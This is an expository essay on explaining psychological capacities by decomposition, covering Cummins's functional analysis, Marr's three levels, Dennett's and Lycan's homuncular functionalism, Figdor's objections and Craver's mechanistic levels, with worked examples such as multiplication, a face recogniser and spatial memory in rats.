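# Levels of mechanistic explanation and the decomposition of psychological capacities

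## What is it to explain a psychological capacity by taking it apart?

A psychological capacity is something a person or animal can do, such as recognise a face, judge how far away a cup is, remember a route or understand a sentence. Psychologists and neuroscientists often explain a capacity by decomposition. They divide it into simpler capacities, or divide the system that has it into parts, and try to show how these together produce the original capacity. They can then decompose each simpler capacity or part in the same way. Philosophers of mind and of science have long argued about what decomposition achieves and how far down it can go. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now apply it to language models.

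Most adults with a pencil can work out that 27 times 32 is 864. A psychologist could learn how long they need, how errors increase as the numbers get longer, and how noise or tiredness affects the result. With enough such data, she could predict quite well who will get the next problem right, but she might still not know how anyone gets from the two numbers to their product.

The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, bases his account of psychological explanation on that difference. He argues against Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 doctrine that scientists explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature and the initial conditions. Psychologists usually call the regularities they discover "effects", and Cummins thinks the name fits because an effect still needs explaining. In the McGurk effect, a listener who watches a speaker's mouth hears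 the consonant that the mouth appears to form. Citing the McGurk effect as the reason someone misheard only describes the mishearing again. Good prediction does not amount to understanding either. People predicted the tides from tables for centuries, and Newton's explanation of the tides did not improve the tables.

Regularities can still help to show how a system works. Cummins imagines two machines that multiply. One works digit by digit, as children learn to at school. The other adds repeatedly, so it finds 32 times 27 by adding 27 to a running total thirty-two times. Both have the same capacity, but the repeated adder takes about twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, while the digit-by-digit machine needs two rows of working in either case. The doubling is a good clue to which machine is which, though nobody would build a theory of multiplication just to explain it. The clue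 is not conclusive, because a third machine could work digit by digit and delay its answers to match the repeated adder's times. Psychologists have had a dispute of this form about mental imagery. The time people take to rotate an imagined object may be a by-product of turning something picture-like in the mind, or people may be using a separate capacity to estimate how long real objects take to turn.

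### Cummins's functional analysis

Cummins set out his positive proposal much earlier, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), and developed it at book length in 1983. Hempel and Ernest Nagel had taken a statement such as "the function of the heart is to circulate the blood" to explain why vertebrates have hearts. Cummins objected that circulating blood does not cause hearts to be there, and that an artificial pump would circulate it too. In his view, the heart's pumping explains something that the system containing it can do. The circulatory system can carry food, oxygen and wastes partly because the heart can pump.

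He then generalised the point. To analyse a capacity *d* of a system *a* is to find other capacities *d*₁ … *d*ₙ, belonging to *a* or to components of *a*, such that the programmed exercise of *d*₁ … *d*ₙ results in, or amounts to, the exercise of *d*. By "programmed" he means only that someone could specify their organisation in a program or flow chart.

His plainest example is an assembly line. The factory divides production into tasks and assigns one to each point on the line. Nobody on the line needs to be able to make the whole product. The line can make it because its workers and machines can do their own tasks, and do them in a certain organised way.

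A worker on the assembly line can do many things besides his task, such as whistle, so Cummins needs a way to say which of the worker's capacities is his function. He defines functions relative to an explanation. An item *x* has the function of φ-ing in a system *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of *s*'s capacity to ψ, just in case *x* can φ in *s* and *A* "appropriately and adequately" accounts for that capacity partly by appeal to *x*'s capacity to φ. If the line makes two products, a worker's task may matter to only one of them.

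The words "appropriately and adequately" therefore matter a great deal, because trivial analyses are easy to produce. Each part of the circulatory system makes a sound, the sounds combine into a general circulatory noise, and the heartbeat makes that noise throb. This is true and has the form of an analysis, but it is a poor reason for calling throbbing a function of the heart. Cummins proposes that an analysis is worth more the less sophisticated the analysing capacities are, the more they differ in kind from the capacity being analysed, and the more complex the organisation needed to produce that capacity from them. Explaining how a program solves logic problems by storing ones and zeros is therefore worth much more than explaining how small noises make up a bigger one, which takes hardly any organisation. Cummins admits that this leaves no sharp line between a real functional analysis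 and a pointless one.

The demand for less sophisticated capacities is also relevant to an old regress problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) points out that if a theorist explains how people use their mental representations by positing an inner agent who interprets them, the agent's own skills need explaining. Homuncular functionalism, which Daniel Dennett and William Lycan developed, allows inner agents as long as each is made of simpler ones, down to the simplest, which need no intelligence.

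An analysis has to stop somewhere, and in 1975 Cummins allowed it to stop at general laws. For example, a physicist explains why an object rises in water by noting that it is less dense than water and using Archimedes' principle to show that the upward force exceeds its weight. This brings the capacity to rise under laws that hold for everything, without dividing it into smaller capacities. Cummins expected biologists to go on analysing organisms into systems, and systems into organs and structures, "until pure physiology takes over" and the simplest capacities can be explained by laws in this way. In a later essay, he denies that bringing something under a law explains it at all, and instead requires an account of how the system's own make-up realises its simplest capacities.

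### Dividing a task and dividing a thing

The assembly line is an easy case partly because the steps of the job match the stations of the factory, with one station for each step. Cummins remarks that this match is common in artefacts because it makes faults easier to diagnose and repair. In other systems, the steps of a process often don't match the physical parts.

Someone who knows nothing of cookery can bake a cake by following a recipe, provided that no single instruction calls for special skill. The recipe analyses baking into stirring, pouring and so on, but it is the whole cook who stirs. Multiplication by the school method looks similar:

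- 2 × 7 is 14, so write 4 and carry 1; 2 × 2 is 4, and the carried 1 makes 5. The first row is 54.
- 3 × 7 is 21, so write 1 and carry 2; 3 × 2 is 6, and the carried 2 makes 8. The second row is 81, shifted one place to give 810.
- Add the rows column by column: 4 and 0, then 5 and 1, then 8. The answer is 864.

This is a respectable analysis by Cummins's standards, because each step is simpler than the whole and the way the steps are organised helps explain the capacity. But adding 5 and 1 is still something the person does and, so far as Cummins knows, not a capacity of any of the person's components.

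The mismatch can also occur in the other direction. An engineer who takes a computer apart finds components that switch voltages, but an explanation of how the computer sorts a list of names may not mention voltage switching. Cummins thinks brains are probably like this.

Correctly dividing a capacity into subtasks therefore doesn't guarantee a correct division of the system into parts, or the reverse. A correct list of subtasks doesn't show what carries them out, or whether each has its own part. A list that would do the job may not even be the one the system uses, as the two multiplying machines show. Cummins cites a stronger result from Smolensky, Legendre and Miyata (1992), who showed that for any parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence) written in a certain programming language, one can construct a neural network that produces the same parses with its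 information spread across many units. An inventory of parts, in turn, doesn't show which of the parts' many activities matter to the capacity.

How serious this gap is depends on what one expects of an explanation. Cummins holds that an analysis of tasks must end in capacities whose physical basis in the system can be shown, since otherwise there is no reason to think the analysis describes how this system does the job. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* is more permissive and argues that an analysis in Cummins's style can meet the philosopher Carl Craver's norms for mechanistic explanation without naming any components. The two positions are closer than they look, because someone who grants that a model without parts explains well if it is true of the person can still ask what evidence, short of finding the parts, would show that it is true. Timing data are one such kind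 of evidence, but a system built differently can produce the same timings.

Psychologists' vocabulary blurs the distinction further. In *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, Atkinson (1998) uses "functional analysis" to mean explaining human capacities through the brain's information-processing components. He takes psychology to define these components by their functions, and he separates functional analysis from both structural analysis and capacity analysis. Such a component, like the short-term store in a textbook diagram of memory, may or may not correspond to a single piece of tissue. In Cummins's usage, a functional analysis need not mention components at all.

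### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who worked on vision in brains and computers, drew a distinction that people easily confuse with decomposition. Marr (1982) held that one must understand an information-processing device at three levels to understand it completely, and he introduced these levels with the example of a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level, one asks what the register does and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds, and Marr derives the reason from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles and paying for each should not change the total, and buying an item and returning it should cost nothing. These conditions define addition, so a register that multiplied the prices would be doing the wrong thing however well it ran.

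The next level, representation and algorithm, concerns how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to get from the prices to the total. Suppose two items cost 3.47 and 2.85. With Arabic numerals and the usual rule, the register adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1; adds 4, 8 and the carried 1, writes 3 and carries 1; and adds 3, 2 and 1 to reach 6.32. The register could instead use binary numerals and a different procedure to get the same total. The choice matters because a notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. For example, powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals, and powers of two are easy to recognize in binary.

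The last level is hardware. The digits might be positions of a notched metal wheel or electrical states in a circuit. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the register on very different hardware.

Marr describes the levels as "coupled, but only loosely", and he infers that some phenomena need explaining at only one or two of them. The afterimage people see after staring at a light bulb can be explained mainly by hardware. The Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two apparent orientations, probably involves a neural network with two stable states, but an explanation based only on the network would omit that the drawing has two equally plausible interpretations as a solid object.

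The division into three levels is less authoritative than its fame suggests. Marr and Poggio's earlier paper, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, distinguished four, with a separate level for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms. Poggio later recalled that the scheme grew out of work on the fly's visual system, where the top level had been the organism's behaviour until Marr insisted on replacing it with computation. That replacement causes a problem when nobody can state the computation in advance. Cummins gives the example of chess. Good players make different moves in the same position, so no single function from positions to moves counts as playing intelligently, and in practice one specifies a chess function by writing an algorithm for it.

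McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, objects more basically that the scheme fails to distinguish two changes of description. One can break a component into smaller ones, or one can keep it whole and stop describing it by its role in the larger system. An air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Calling it simply a valve omits its role without dividing it into parts. McClamrock concludes that how many levels of organisation a system has is an empirical matter, and that a computer running one program on top of another may have many. He would keep Marr's distinctions as kinds of question to ask about each level. This seems right, and it matters for decomposition because someone could answer all of Marr's questions about the cash register as a whole without examining how any of its wheels works.

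### What a "level" ranks

Craver (2015), in *Levels*, offers a way to keep such uses of the word apart. Of any talk of levels he asks what kinds of item it ranks, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items on the same level. The answers differ a good deal from one use to the next:

| Use of "level" | What does it rank? | What makes one item higher? | What puts two items on the same level? |
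|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Objects | It is larger | They are of similar size |
| Marr's levels | Properties of one whole system | The lower one realises it | They answer the same kind of question, such as what the system computes and why |
| Parts and wholes | Wholes and their parts, with what each does | It has the other as a part | There is no general answer, except that a part is never level with its whole |

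On Craver's reading, Marr's levels are levels of realisation. The hardware, the algorithm and the computation all belong to the whole cash register, whereas a kidney is only one of the parts of an animal that regulate its water balance. Confusing levels of realisation with levels of composition or size creates puzzles. Things of very different sizes can act on each other, as when a five-millimetre louse attaches itself to a thirteen-metre whale. It is much stranger to say that the register's algorithm causes its addition, because carrying out the algorithm is how the register adds.

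Some philosophers would give up the vocabulary of levels. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, cite Eronen's argument that the more specific notions of scale and composition can replace levels, and Potochnik's that there is no useful general notion of explanatory level. Craver thinks the metaphor is too basic to abandon but should be used carefully. His three questions are useful on either view, because a claim about levels has no definite content if the first two cannot be answered for it.

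It is unclear whether repeatedly dividing a psychological capacity leads without a break to neurons and molecules. Functional analysis divides multiplication into tasks such as recalling that 2 times 7 is 14 and keeping a carried 1 in mind, which are still things that a person does. Neurons and molecules are parts of the person. Craver's levels of mechanisms rank parts by what they contribute, which is different from ranking tasks by difficulty. Cummins illustrates the distance between psychology and these parts with an image from Leibniz, who imagined enlarging a thinking machine until one could walk into it as into a mill, and expected to find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. The division of tasks may at some point become a division of parts and continue downwards, or it may stop, in which case something other than division has to connect the tasks to neurons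 and molecules.

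## How do Dennett and Lycan get from a mind to mindless parts?

Suppose someone says that a woman sees a cup because her brain forms an image of it and something inside her looks at the image. Looking at an image is itself seeing, so if seeing always requires an image and a viewer, the inner viewer needs another image and another viewer, and so on without end. Philosophers call the inner viewer a homunculus, Latin for "little man". The same regress arises if an inner agent is used to explain how she understands sentences or retrieves memories.

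We could stop the series by saying that the first homunculus simply sees, with no image or viewer inside him, but that would leave his seeing unexplained. Elliott Sober notes in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* (1982) that philosophers of mind often illustrate this mistake with Molière's joke about a sleeping potion that works by its "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep.

Homunculi can be hard to spot in laboratory research. *Reductionism ad absurdum*, an article in the journal *Kybernetes*, argues that neuroscientists who "decode" an animal's neural signals are standing in for an observer who would have to be inside the animal's brain. For example, a researcher may be able to tell from a rat's neurons which way the rat is facing without having shown that anything in the rat uses those neurons to tell its direction.

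### Less clever at every layer

The psychologist Fred Attneave defended homunculi around 1960. Sober groups him with Jerry Fodor and Dennett as holding that a theorist may posit homunculi if they have more rudimentary abilities than the person they inhabit. *Reductionism ad absurdum* cites a 2015 paper by Nizami, who thinks that Attneave's scheme is wrong and that Dennett's apparently derives from it.

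Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, imagined a little man in the head who ties a person's shoes by following written instructions. Fodor argued that the story, though a joke, has some explanatory content, all of it in the instructions. The little man is only a "representative pro tem" for the psychological faculties that apply them, and Fodor knew of no correct theory of those faculties. On this view, a homunculus is a placeholder for faculties not yet explained, and it is harmless as long as someone eventually explains them. Stich and Nichols call Fodor's paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explaining behaviour by knowledge that the agent cannot consciously consult, and they list Dennett and Lycan among those who developed the idea.

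In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975), Dennett argued that psychologists must explain intelligence, or, if they dislike the word, why behaviour is so generally adaptive, without appealing to intelligence. (The law of effect is the behaviourists' principle that animals tend to repeat actions that have had good results.) Crediting an intelligent Creator breaks this rule, and so does putting clever homunculi at the controls of the nervous system. A psychologist may still posit homunculi for a time, provided she goes on to replace them with less clever ones until no remaining task takes any intelligence. Dennett calls this discharging the homunculi.

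Dennett's best-known description of the procedure is in *Brainstorms* (1978). A programmer wants a computer that can understand questions in English. She first divides it into subsystems, whose tasks she also describes in mental terms, such as evaluating, remembering, discriminating and overseeing. She then divides each subsystem into smaller and less clever ones. She ends with homunculi that can only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers when told to, and a machine can replace them.

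Suppose the question is whether Paris is larger than Lyon. One subsystem interprets the question, another fetches the two populations, and a third picks the larger number. A simple circuit can do the third job, without any concept of a city, by subtracting one number from the other and checking the sign. The first job is much harder, because it requires working out that "larger" here probably means more people, not more land. The programmer has therefore discharged the third homunculus but still has to discharge the first, which is fairly clever.

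The regress of inner agents ends because programmers reach operations that circuits can perform. Making each layer less clever than the last would not guarantee this, since a quantity can shrink forever without reaching zero, as in the series 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Dennett's answer therefore shows that explaining a mind by inner agents need not be circular, but someone still has to break each particular capacity down into operations that circuits can perform. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still thinks the account is basically right, but he now believes he stopped one step too early, at neurons.

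### Lycan's case against software and hardware

Dennett's programmer can work without knowing how the machine was built. Some philosophers took this as a model of the mind, with psychology as the software and the brain as the hardware.

The introduction to *Brainstorms* recounts how they came to it. Earlier physicalists, the type identity theorists, held that creatures with a mental property in common must also have a physical property in common. In symbols, for every mental predicate *M* there is a physical predicate *P* such that

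for all *x*, *Mx* if and only if *Px*.

Dennett thinks this is far too strong even for clocks. A grandfather clock, a digital wristwatch and a sundial can all show that it is ten in the morning, but no description in physical and chemical terms could fit all such things and nothing else. Turing machine functionalists therefore replace *P* with a description of a program. A Turing machine is an abstract computer defined by a finite table of instructions. On this view, two creatures both believe that snow is white if both realise a certain Turing machine in a certain logical state, whatever they are physically made of. Jan Faye (2019) points out that the view presupposes that one could simulate a mind in either biological or non-biological matter. Dennett rejected Turing machine functionalism because he saw no more reason to think that two believers share a program than to think that their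 brains are physically identical.

Lycan objected to functionalists who describe a person twice, once abstractly as a program and once concretely as a brain, and assign everything psychological to the abstract description. He argued that nature has no such single division between function and structure. He developed this view in *Form, Function and Feel* (1981), in his book *Consciousness* (1987) and in "The Continuity of Levels of Nature", which appeared in an anthology he edited in 1990.

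Even computers fit the division into function and structure badly. A processor adds numbers with a circuit called an adder, which consists of logic gates, which in turn consist of transistors. An engineer who designs adders treats the gates as the structure that carries out addition, while an engineer who arranges transistors treats being a gate as the function the transistors have to perform together. Both are right, so it would be pointless to ask whether gates are really function or structure.

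In *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, Gregory Johnson (2009) puts Lycan's point in general form. If an entity *C*₁ is part of a larger entity *B*₁ and has parts *D*₁, *D*₂ and *D*₃, then its function is what it is for and its structure is those three parts. But *D*₁ also has a function and a structure of still smaller parts, so "function" and "structure" are relative to a level. Lycan places psychological capacities just below the whole organism and several levels above the biology of neurons, and he calls it "implausible" to place them directly at the level of neuroanatomy.

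Lycan also claims that a psychological capacity gets its function from natural selection, and that describing something by its purpose is a matter of degree. A description of a whole capacity, such as recognising faces, is strongly purposive. Descriptions of its parts are less purposive at lower levels, until it is more natural to describe the parts mechanically. Lycan thinks that in single organisms this gradual loss of purpose corresponds "rather nicely" to the levels of nature, so that the hierarchy of homunculi is also a hierarchy of natural things.

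### The face recogniser, step by step

Lycan illustrates this with a device that recognises faces. He invented the details and does not claim that people work this way. At the top level, he describes the device only by its purpose.

Johnson reports five subsystems one level down. A program starts only when the input is a face seen from the left, right or front. A viewpoint locator identifies the view, and an analyser uses that information to code the relevant features. A librarian compares the code with codes in memory and, if one matches, reads that code's identification tag. The librarian passes the tag to a public relations officer, who directs a motor subroutine to speak the name.

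Dividing recognition into coding, comparing and looking up explains how a system could name people although none of its parts can. It also suggests why someone may know a face but be unable to produce the name, since the fault could lie anywhere after the librarian's match. But the division leaves several things unexplained. The program starts only for faces, so something must already have told faces from other objects, and none of the five parts has that job. The viewpoint locator has to tell a profile from a front view, which is itself a small recognition task. The librarian needs a standard for how alike two codes must be to count as a match, because a face never looks exactly the same twice. No part has the task of adding new faces to the memory.

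Lycan next divides the analyser into a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which turns each square of the grid into binary code. These parts could code a face without knowing what a face is, since they would code a teapot in the same way. However, the analyser's task was to code the *relevant* features, and the grid records every square. The librarian now has to work out which features are relevant, which is partly why the analyser needs less intelligence. For example, if dark squares count as 1, a row across the two eyes might come out as 01100110. If the same face moves one square to the right, the row becomes 00110011. The two rows agree in only four of their eight places, the average for two random rows. A librarian that simply counted agreements would miss the match, so it needs some way to allow for changes of position, lighting and expression.

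The scanner in turn consists of a light meter and a part that reports 0 or 1 depending on how dark the square is. The remaining task is to compare a reading with a fixed value, much like picking the larger of two numbers, and Dennett would let a machine do it. This explains how each square gets its digit, but Lycan still has to assume that the fixed value is sensibly chosen and that there is a way to visit the squares in a known order. Without that order, the librarian could not tell which square each digit came from.

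At the last step he explains the light meter by photosensitive chemicals. Light changes the chemicals, and the change alters the reading. This step assumes some chemistry and a way of turning a chemical change into a reading. It doesn't require the chemicals to know that light has fallen on them, so the homunculi on this branch are discharged.

Lycan breaks down the analyser but leaves the other four subsystems much as he introduced them. The analyser is probably the easiest to break down, because engineers already know how to build cameras. He does not break down the librarian, which has the hardest task. The example shows what decomposing a psychological capacity all the way down to chemistry would look like, but it gives little reason to expect that this can be done for the parts of recognition that seem to need intelligence.

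### The argument for continuity

Lycan's general argument does not depend on the example. From Johnson's account, one can reconstruct it as follows:

1. A psychological capacity divides into simpler capacities, and these divide again until none needs intelligence. (This is empirical. Psychologists have to find a division that is true of people.)
2. Each of these simpler capacities belongs to a real part of the organism, and that part has parts of its own. (This is empirical too, and somebody has to check it for each capacity.)
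3. Anything that has parts and also contributes to something larger has both a function and a structure, and which of them one describes depends on the level one starts from. (This is conceptual.)
4. Purposiveness comes in degrees and declines from each part to its own parts. (That it comes in degrees is conceptual, and that it declines in this way is empirical.)
5. In a single organism, the degrees of purposiveness correspond to levels of nature. (This is empirical.)
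6. Therefore the hierarchy of homunculi is one stretch of the hierarchy that runs from organisms through cells to molecules, and no single break divides function from structure.

The conceptual premise, that "function" and "structure" are relative to a level, is the most secure. It defeats one argument for the software picture, because relative terms can't mark a unique boundary between mind and brain. But the premise doesn't show that the descent is gradual. Each level could count as structure relative to the level above and function relative to the level below, even if there were a large gap between two of them. Whether there is such a gap between the last psychological subsystem and the first neural one depends on the empirical premises.

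Of these, the claim that each simpler capacity belongs to a part is the most open to objection. It fails for Cummins's cook, who carries out every step of the recipe himself. Johnson also rejects it, because he thinks finding the tissue that performs a function is identification rather than further decomposition.

The claims about purpose are doubtful for another reason. Dennett ranks parts by cleverness and Lycan ranks them by purpose, and the two rankings can differ. A heart valve has an obvious purpose but no intelligence. The light-sensitive pigments of the eye are far down in any decomposition of sight, yet natural selection has shaped them for detecting light as surely as it has shaped the eye. Purpose eventually disappears, since a carbon atom in the pigment has no purpose, but it need not decrease evenly from one level to the next.

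It is also unclear what would count as testing the match between purpose and levels, because Lycan defines a level loosely. For him a level is a "nexus of interesting lawlike generalizations", and different kinds of generalisation make different levels. Johnson doubts that Lycan meant this as a precise criterion. Taken strictly, it can conflict with the ordering by parts and wholes that the argument also uses. The philosopher Carrie Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, points out that the same equations of angular momentum apply to planets, ballerinas and atomic nuclei. Those laws would put a ballerina on the same level as the nuclei of her atoms, although they are many levels apart in composition. Lycan could reply that a level requires a cluster of generalisations, and that ballerinas and nuclei share few others. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the number of levels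 between a capacity and a neuron depend largely on the judgement of whoever is counting.

### Must the parts be less intelligent than the whole?

Figdor thinks the descent through less and less clever agents is unnecessary from the start. She finds three conditions in homuncular functionalism. The parts must have different capacities from the whole, those capacities must be simpler, and both conditions must hold at each further layer until nothing cognitive remains. Lycan combined the first two in a 1991 paper on connectionist networks, where he described a team of homunculi who are "individually more specialized and less talented" than the person.

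Figdor thinks scientists routinely break these conditions without making their explanations worse. A machine lifts boxes partly because a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers. A piano string vibrates, and so do its molecules. Psychologists and neuroscientists also break the conditions when they explain mental capacities. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 1981 model of learning describes systems that anticipate and predict, and the two suggested that it might apply to assemblies of neurons as well as to people and dogs. Two decades later, Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used the model to simulate patterns of activity in real neurons.

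Her main example is the drift-diffusion model of simple decisions, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. A volunteer sees a blurred picture and presses one key for a house and another for a face. According to the model, evidence builds up noisily over time until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the volunteer then responds. In the simplest version, the evidence starts halfway between the thresholds, and the probability of an error is

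1 / (1 + e^(*va*/*s*²)),

where *v* is the average rate at which evidence builds up, *a* is the distance between the thresholds and *s* is the amount of noise. If *va*/*s*² is 2, the volunteer makes errors about 12 per cent of the time. If she is in a hurry and halves the distance between the thresholds, she answers sooner but makes errors about 27 per cent of the time. Researchers fitted the model to people first, and a group led by Shamik Dasgupta later used it to study decisions in fruit flies. Figdor concludes that such models give scientists an objective test of which things can decide, much as the equations of angular momentum give them a test of which things rotate. If parts of a brain pass the test, then parts of a brain decide.

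A homuncular functionalist might answer that parts do not *really* decide. Dennett said something close to this in reply to the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who had argued that it makes no sense to ascribe psychological capacities to parts of a person. He replied that scientists ascribe only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of those capacities. Figdor seems right to object that if theorists may always reinterpret a word like "decide" when it applies to a part, no discovery could count against their view.

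Her examples from outside psychology show only that a part can do the same kind of thing as the whole without spoiling an explanation, not that the repetition explains anything. The camshaft helps the engine to run by lifting the valve covers, but it would help just as much if it pushed them sideways, so the shared word "lift" adds nothing to the explanation.

Sober gives a better example: an organism may be able to digest its food partly because it houses a parasite that can digest it. Here the part's capacity does explain the whole's. He allows that the same could be true of minds. If surgeons found an intelligent little man in someone's head, connected to that person's senses and muscles, they would learn a great deal about how the person avoids walking into walls, but not what seeing is. According to Sober, an intelligent homunculus can explain a particular event, such as someone's seeing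 a page now, but not a general kind, such as seeing, because the homunculus's own seeing is another instance of that kind.

This distinction provides the best reply to Figdor, but it requires homuncular functionalists to give up the demand that parts be less intelligent at *every* step. They should ask only that an explanation of what a capacity consists in eventually reach parts that lack it, since the original regress objection supports nothing stronger. A circuit that decides may then help to explain why a person decides, as long as someone can explain the circuit's deciding in terms of cells that do not decide.

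Figdor would probably answer that equations can tell us what deciding is without anyone breaking the decider down into parts. However, the equations describe a pattern of errors and response times, and systems that work differently inside can produce the same pattern, as Cummins's multiplying machines can. She also asks what would be missing if scientists could explain mechanistically, at every level where a capacity appears, how the things at that level come to have it. Nothing would be missing, but unless the capacity appears at every level, however low, the explanation at the lowest level where it does appear must use parts that lack it. Her own example suggests what those parts might do, since building up evidence to a threshold is adding and then comparing two numbers, which are jobs Dennett gave to his most stupid homunculi.

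Dennett can accept the weaker requirement without much loss, since he needed only for the decomposition to end in mindless parts. Lycan would lose more, because he fitted psychology into the levels of nature by supposing that purpose declines with each lower level of composition. The picture of ever less talented homunculi made that easy to believe. But if a circuit several layers down can do what the whole person does, neither its talent nor its purpose shows how far down it is. Lycan would then have to order his levels by what is part of what, and find out separately which parts are clever.

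## What is a mechanism, and what makes one thing a lower level than another?

If cleverness and purpose don't show how far down a part is, Lycan has to order his levels by what is part of what. Biologists routinely do something similar. They explain how a thing works by describing its mechanism, and the parts of that mechanism often have mechanisms of their own. Philosophers of biology have used this practice to define levels more exactly than Lycan did, although their levels don't cover all of nature as his do.

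### Entities, activities and organisation

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from set-up conditions to termination conditions. One of their examples is how one neuron signals to another across a synapse, the junction between them. An electrical signal reaches the end of the first neuron and depolarises it, making the inside of the cell less negative relative to the outside. The neuron then releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second neuron and depolarise it too.

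The entities here are the neurons, transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities are releasing, diffusing, binding and depolarising. Machamer and colleagues insist on both, because entities cause things only by doing something. Penicillin cures pneumonia through what it does to the infection, and nobody could know that aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches without knowing that it does relieve them. Machamer and colleagues also know of no activity in neurobiology or molecular biology that occurs without an entity performing it.

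This asks for more than Cummins's functional analysis does, since his recipe lists activities without naming any parts of the cook.

Organisation covers where the entities are, what shape they have and which way they face, as well as the order, rate and duration of the activities. It matters a great deal in the part of the example that Machamer and colleagues describe most fully, the depolarisation of the first neuron. At rest, the inside of a neuron is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. Its membrane contains channels, which are proteins that can let sodium ions through. One stretch of each protein is a corkscrew-shaped helix with evenly spaced positive charges. The channel then works as follows:

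1. Depolarisation spreads along the membrane and repels the positive charges on the helix.
2. The helix turns, which opens a pore through the membrane.
3. The protein bends and moves hairpin-shaped loops into the pore. The charges on these loops make the pore selective for sodium.
4. Sodium ions move into the cell by diffusion and electrical attraction, and the voltage inside rises, reaching a peak of roughly +50 millivolts.

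If the charges on the helix were negative, the same depolarisation would attract them, and the channel would not open in this way. Machamer and colleagues prefer the term "set-up conditions" to "inputs" because the charges are already there before the mechanism starts and do not enter it from outside. They also avoid "outputs", since nothing has to come out of a mechanism when it finishes. This one ends with more sodium inside the cell and a higher voltage.

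A complete description has what they call productive continuity. In the sequence A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity that produces the next stage, and a missing arrow leaves a gap in the explanation. For example, someone who knows that a neuron releases transmitter after its axon terminal depolarises, but not that calcium enters the cell in between, could predict the release but not explain how depolarisation causes it.

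Stuart Glennan had earlier defined a mechanism as a system whose parts interact according to "direct causal laws". Machamer and colleagues object that biologists rarely have such laws. Ohm's law describes part of how neurons signal, but molecular biologists explain how proteins bind to regions of DNA without a law that describes it. Machamer and colleagues require only that a mechanism work in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. They drew their account from molecular biology and neurobiology, and left open whether it also fits cognitive mechanisms.

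### One activity inside another

Mechanisms also contain other mechanisms. The opening of sodium channels is part of depolarisation, which is part of chemical transmission, which is part of most of what the central nervous system does. Machamer and colleagues call this a nested hierarchy. Biologists follow it down until they reach components that their field accepts without further explanation.

The arrows show the order in which activities happen, whereas a step down a nested hierarchy goes from an activity to something that helps make it up. Release, diffusion and binding follow one another within the same mechanism. The opening of the channels, by contrast, is part of the depolarisation of the neuron's end.

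Craver defines levels by this second relation. *X*'s φ-ing is at a lower mechanistic level than *S*'s ψ-ing if and only if *X*'s φ-ing is a component in *S*'s ψ-ing. For example, *S*'s ψ-ing might be the end of the neuron depolarising, and *X*'s φ-ing a sodium channel opening. To be a component, *X*'s φ-ing must take place within *S*'s ψ-ing, in space or time, and contribute to it. As a first approximation, Craver takes a part to contribute if it plays a necessary role in a collection of parts that together suffice for the activity. The next section covers how experimenters can find out whether a part contributes.

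The definition ranks activities or properties rather than objects as such. Craver points out that people explain why an elephant has large ears or how it circulates its blood, not the elephant itself, and its ears may help with one thing it does but not another.

Requiring a contribution also excludes many parts that formal theories of parts and wholes allow. In classical mereology, the standard theory of this kind, everything is a part of itself, and any two things make up a third, however unrelated they are. If someone divided Craver's dog Spike into four slices from front to back, the theory would count each slice as a part of him, but a biologist would not divide him that way to explain how he breathes or runs.

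Classical mereology also treats things with the same parts as the same thing. Craver imagines someone rearranging all the cells of a hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, into a bust of the Dalai Lama. The bust would have the same mass as the hippocampus but could not process information as the hippocampus does. Mass is an aggregate property, the sum of the parts' masses however they are arranged. In a mechanism, the parts do something together that depends on their arrangement. This need not be mysterious or complicated. Povich and Craver note in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* that two toothpicks, one stacked across the other, can catapult a raisin, which neither toothpick could do alone.

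### From a maze to a receptor

Craver's main example of levels of mechanisms comes from research on spatial memory, which lets an animal find its way around, as when a rat learns to run efficiently through a maze.

| Position | Entity | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The rat, with its spatial memory system | Learns to navigate the maze |
| One step down | The hippocampus | Forms a map of locations and orientations in the maze |
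| Two steps down | Synapses between pyramidal cells, a type of neuron in the hippocampus | Become stronger |
| Three steps down | NMDA receptors, proteins at these synapses | Open |

The strengthening in the third row is long-term potentiation. After rapid and repeated stimulation of the first neuron, signals cross the synapse more effectively. The stimulation depolarises the second neuron and opens its NMDA receptors, which sets off further changes. One could continue down to the chemistry of the receptor protein and the shape changes that open it.

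Each row is part of the row above it and is supposed to contribute to it, but the evidence is weaker for the steps nearest to psychology. Craver writes that NMDA receptors are known to contribute to long-term potentiation. He is more cautious about the steps above, writing that the hippocampus "is thought to" form a map and that changes in synapses are thought to explain this only in part.

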